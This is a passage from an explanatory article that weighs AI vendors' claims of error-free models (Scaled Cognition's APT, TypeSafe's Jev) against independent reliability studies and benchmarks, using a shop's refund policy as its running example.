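6. **Apply the rule.** The claim passes if the assistant answers at least 97% of the questions and makes no more than one confirmed error. An assistant that errs once in 10,000 answers has about a 5% chance of passing the error limit, and one that errs once in 100,000 has about a 92% chance.
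7. **Look for weak spots.** The shop reports the results for gift cards and other small groups separately, with an upper bound for each. It also asks 500 of the questions 20 times each to find any that the assistant answers inconsistently.
8. **Test again after changes.** If the vendor updates the model or corrects an error, the count goes back to zero. The shop draws new questions for the next test, because the vendor has now seen the old ones.

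## Do vendors' promises of error-free models match the measurements?

The public evidence falls well short of the strongest promises. Scaled Cognition, a start-up, says its model eliminates hallucinations, but there appears to be no public technical report or outside test of the model. TypeSafe, another start-up, says its model can't hallucinate. This is true mainly because the model can't write sentences, but it can still pick a wrong answer. Researchers who tested better-known models in 2026 found them inconsistent, even on questions most people find easy.

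### A promise of no wrong answers

Scaled Cognition (2026) announced $100 million in new funding in June. Its main model, APT (Agentic Pretrained Transformer), talks to customers and takes actions for them, such as changing a flight. The company says that APT eliminates hallucinations and guarantees compliance with policy, and that it is smaller, cheaper and more accurate than the leading general-purpose models. Vinod Khosla, whose firm led the investment, called it "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". Dan Roth, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that AI systems have to be "provably reliable", according to PYMNTS's *Scaled Cognition Raises $100 Million to Address AI Hallucinations* (2026).

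As Khosla puts it, the promise is zero violations, so even a very low error rate would break it. Scaled Cognition expects businesses to automate more than a billion customer service interactions with its models within a year. If one in 10,000 went wrong, there would be more than 100,000 errors.

### Actions instead of tokens

Dan Klein, the chief technology officer, explained the design on the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026. He argues that it is very hard to say in advance what an ordinary model's stream of tokens can or can't do, whereas a program can allow or forbid actions. APT therefore works with actions, and it also tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go. Baseten's product page *APT-1 (Agentic Pretrained Transformer)* adds that the model enforces a business's policies through constraints in its architecture instead of instructions in a prompt, and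 that it checks that an action has gone through before telling the customer so.

Suppose the shop used a design in which the model reads a customer's message and proposes an action, such as a full refund for a certain order. Software then looks up the delivery date and blocks the refund if more than 30 days have passed. As long as the records and the software are correct, a customer can't get a full refund on day 45, however she words her request. This works like token masking but restricts actions instead of words, which suits the shop better because its policy is about refunds.

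Such a rule doesn't prevent other errors. If the customer bought two kettles last week, the model might still refund the wrong one. It might offer store credit to someone owed a refund, unless another rule forbids that. Or it might issue store credit correctly and then write that a full refund is on its way. Tracking information could prevent some of these mistakes. For example, a system could copy an account balance straight from the database instead of generating the digits, though this doesn't help if it looks up the wrong account.

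Klein claims less than Khosla does. He says that the design avoids "huge classes" of hallucinations and allows much stronger guarantees, but he also points out that people rarely define "hallucination". For example, if a system retrieves the right answer and then rewords it, it is unclear how much the meaning can change before the result counts as a hallucination. Without a written specification that settles such questions, nobody can prove that APT eliminates hallucinations, and a customer who finds a wrong answer may be told that it isn't one.

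### Practice conversations

Web text seldom records which action should follow from a conversation, so Scaled Cognition had to generate its own training data. According to Baseten, all of the data is synthetic, and Scaled Cognition trained the model further through self-play, in which AI agents talk to each other.

Klein contrasts this with chess and Go, where even two players who move at random produce a winner, and training can then favour the winner's moves. A customer service conversation has no winner, so the company simulates the customer, the agent, the business's software, its policies and each side's goals. For the shop, one agent might play a customer who demands a refund on day 45 while another applies the policy. A program could then check whether the order ended up with store credit.

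Klein acknowledges that generated data can be useless if nobody makes sure it is good. Simulated customers may also ask for different things than real ones do. Even with excellent data, the company's reinforcement learning only raises an average score. Klein says the company has done for conversation what verifiable rewards did for coding. Those rewards made models much better at programming but didn't make their code error-free, so the comparison supports only a claim of improvement. Any guarantee would have to come from the constraints on actions.

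### First place on a benchmark

Scaled Cognition ranks APT-1 "#1 on agentic benchmarks" on its home page, *Conversational AI*. A model can rank first and still make many errors if its rivals make more.

Klein himself criticizes scores that only count average successes. He would rather have a system that handles 70% of scenarios correctly every time than one that averages 90%. Pass^k measures this kind of consistency, and he says the company focuses on it in its internal tests. If the company published those results, buyers would learn far more from them than from a ranking.

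The original τ-bench also had faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

APT has customers in banking, health care, telecoms and insurance, and Genesys, which sells call-centre software, uses it in its platform. Some demanding buyers evidently find it useful. But Genesys has also invested in Scaled Cognition, and customers' impressions deserve less weight because they could overlook APT's errors. Klein says that when businesses complain to his team about another model's hallucinations, the team often finds five times as many as the business had noticed, because people spot only the glaring ones.

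### Can one model check another?

Many companies try to make a model reliable by having a second model check it. Klein objects that this is slow, expensive and hard to reason about. His main objection is that the two models fail on the same cases, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If the checker fails independently of the model and catches 80% of its errors, 4% of answers are still wrong. Klein expects about 18%, which would mean the checker catches only one error in ten. Over a 20-turn conversation, the chance of no errors is 44% if failures are independent and 2% on Klein's figure.

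Klein's numbers are illustrative, but *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test of how well models understand images, provides some data. On its counting questions, accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and every model failed on the same 61.8% of questions. So about 85% of the best model's errors were on questions that every other model also got wrong. The overlap was smaller for other skills. Every model failed on the same 37.2% of text recognition questions and the same 28.1% of visual reasoning questions.

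This supports Klein, with some reservations. Two models that fail on the same question may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would reveal the problem. The questions are also about pictures, while the shop's are about orders.

His argument is much weaker against checkers that aren't language models. A program that counts the days since delivery can have bugs, but there is no reason to expect it to fail on the cases that confuse a model. Another vendor, called Probably, builds its product on filtering, with a validator that checks answers against the data. Such a check can catch a wrong date or total if the data contains the right one, but it can't determine whether the model answered the question the user meant to ask.

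Scaled Cognition's slogan is that reliability should be "not bolted on after the fact", but its product APT also checks that an action has succeeded before confirming it. Whether a check is part of the product or separate from it makes little difference to a guarantee, as long as the check is sound and nothing can bypass it.

### A model that can only choose

TypeSafe, founded by former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, makes a model called Jev that does not generate text. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) says that Jev makes fast decisions for other software to use and "can't" hallucinate.

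A developer sends Jev some text and a question with a fixed form. Jev can choose one of several options, give a score, or estimate the probability of a "yes", as Kumari (2026) explains in *What is Jev?*. The documentation limits the number of options to 255, according to Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate*.

This does guarantee the form of the output. If the options are $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the model divides all of its probability among them:

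$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x) = 1.$$

The model can only output options from the list, so a program that expects one of them will never receive an essay or a misspelt label. Almeida describes errors of this type as mathematically impossible. But the equation holds whether or not the chosen option is right. A random number generator that picks from the list would also satisfy the equation, and with 255 options it would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

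Suppose the shop uses Jev to choose between a full refund, store credit and no refund for an order that arrived 45 days ago. Jev will always return one of the three, and it may return the full refund. This risk is considerable because Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to Jev's own documentation, the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. The shop would have to calculate the number of days with an ordinary program, which could then apply the policy without Jev. Jev would be more useful for deciding whether a rambling complaint is a refund request.

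The list may also lack the right answer. In an unsettled case like the replacement kettle, the right decision may be to ask a manager, which the model can't choose unless the shop includes that option.

Protos argues that hallucinations require sentences or factual claims, so a model that writes neither avoids them trivially. Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, similarly calls the promise "close to a definitional guarantee". Such a model can still make wrong decisions, such as denying a customer a refund she is owed.

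Narrowing the output does remove some errors. If the shop writes one accurate reply for each option, no customer will read an invented policy, although some may get a reply that doesn't apply to them. An ordinary language model could offer the same protection if software masked every token that doesn't lead to a listed option.

Neely's main worry is that a model like Jev leaves no written reasoning to inspect. He accepts that written reasoning has never faithfully recorded how a model reaches an answer, but he considers it the closest thing outsiders have to an audit trail. The law also requires an explanation for some regulated decisions.

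### Are Jev's probabilities accurate?

For a buyer, TypeSafe's claim about confidence matters more than its claim about hallucinations. Almeida says a new training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, gives Jev calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities were calibrated on the shop's questions, the shop could act on the confident decisions and send the rest to staff.

Almeida explains calibration as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy, but this is a weaker property than calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it claims 99% confidence, and 60% of the time when it claims 90%. Its accuracy rises with its confidence, but it is badly overconfident at both levels. A shop that trusted the 99% figure would expect one error in 100 such decisions and get 20.

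Calibration also tends to get worse on unfamiliar questions, as the RLCR experiments showed, so the shop would need to test calibration on its own messages. Botmonster Tech found no public benchmark scores, weights or model card (a standard summary of a model's training and tests) for Jev. Almeida refers to published evaluations, but a buyer would still need results from someone other than the vendor.

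### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the broadest independent study of reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as multi-step web research. They also used τ-bench, but only the 26 airline tasks in which the audit had found no errors.

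Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. The researchers ran every task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions and the costs.
- Robustness is how well an agent copes when conditions change. They reworded the instructions, changed data formats and simulated faults such as timeouts. If rewording lowers the success rate from 80% to 72%, the score is 72/80, or 0.9.
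- Predictability is whether an agent's confidence reveals when it will fail. They asked each agent to rate its own confidence after finishing a task.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules, such as the duty to verify a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

For outcome consistency, they take the share of successful runs $\hat p$ for each task, calculate

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

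and average the result over all tasks. With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets the same consistency score as one that always succeeds, because the researchers want to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose one agent succeeds every time on eight tasks out of ten and never on the other two, while another succeeds in four runs out of five on every task. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36.

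Five runs give only a rough estimate, which is too high for erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, with the most serious consequences each time, still gets a safety score of 0.99.

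### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations.

Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others, even when the researchers had turned off random sampling. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, which can vary with how busy a server is, and these differences are enough to change what an agent does. Reasoning models ran with their default settings because users can't turn off random sampling in them. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach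 a task.

Most models handled timeouts and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. This is a problem for customer service, where customers phrase the same request in different ways. Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better than older models' did. On GAIA, however, newer models were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse.

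The safety results were more encouraging. The latest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. But every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of error the shop wants to avoid.

The study supports Roth's complaint that a leading model can answer a question brilliantly and then get it wrong the second time. It can't show whether Scaled Cognition has solved the problem, because neither APT nor Jev was among the 15 models. Its 26 tasks are also far too few to test a claim of near-perfect reliability. The researchers used only one agent setup per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and chose the weights in the overall score themselves, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

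### Easy questions, asked more than once

Newer models still have this problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should find easy. For example, the models had to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them, and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original question and three close variations.

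The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every group. But when the researchers required consistent success across a group, the average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In a comparison of 12 of the models, the weakest got at least one answer right in almost every group but succeeded consistently in only 18.6% of them.

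Much of the fall from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic rather than evidence of a hidden weakness. If four independent answers are each correct 97% of the time, all four will be correct only about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to anyone who delegates a series of easy tasks.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers included an original question only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 got it wrong in at least one of four attempts, so they left out every question that those models always got right. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress over six months, but some of that may be a result of this selection, because a question that an older model failed by bad luck will tend to look easier in the next test.

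The researchers work at Google and included Google's models in the test, so the study isn't fully independent. But a competitor's model came first, which makes favouritism less of a worry.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. The exam is therefore weaker evidence about a shop that handles refunds by text. It also consists of single questions, without tools or policies, while Scaled Cognition's promises cover long conversations that end in an action.

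### There is no single hallucination rate

These November results are among the latest measurements of how often leading models hallucinate, if a confidently stated wrong count is a hallucination, and they differ widely. The best models gave wrong answers to 2% to 4% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, while no model correctly answered more than 27.5% of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*.

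The rankings also change with the questions. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra did worse than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours, and Qwen-3.8-Max did worse than another model, Seed-Evolving, at counting. A vendor who quotes one hallucination rate, for its own model or a rival's, has to say what the questions were. Roth, for example, warns about systems that make mistakes 30% of the time, but the same model's error rate could be far higher or lower depending on the task.

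### Which promises have outsiders tested?

The independent studies mostly confirm the problems that vendors describe in other companies' models, but they provide much less evidence that the vendors' own models are better.

| Claim | Public evidence | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models are inconsistent | Rabanser and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues found this | Results for the buyer's own tasks |
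| Models that check each other share errors | *HumanSightBench* found large overlaps on images | Tests on policies and conversations |
| APT eliminates hallucinations and always follows policy | Statements by the company and its investor | A specification, a proof and an outside test |
| APT is more accurate than leading models | A ranking on the company's home page | Results that others can reproduce |
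| Jev never returns an option outside the list | This follows from the design | Little, if the software works as described |
| Jev's probabilities are calibrated | Statements by the company | Outside tests on unfamiliar questions |

Scaled Cognition could fill much of this gap quickly by letting an outside auditor count the errors in a random sample of its billion interactions a year. An error-free sample of about 30,000 would support a claim of 99.99%. To support Khosla's claim, the company would instead have to publish the rules that APT enforces and prove that no action or sentence can break them. Nothing that Klein has described in public amounts to such a proof for everything that APT writes to customers, which would be much harder than a proof for actions. The latter seems feasible, because a program can check a refund against a policy.
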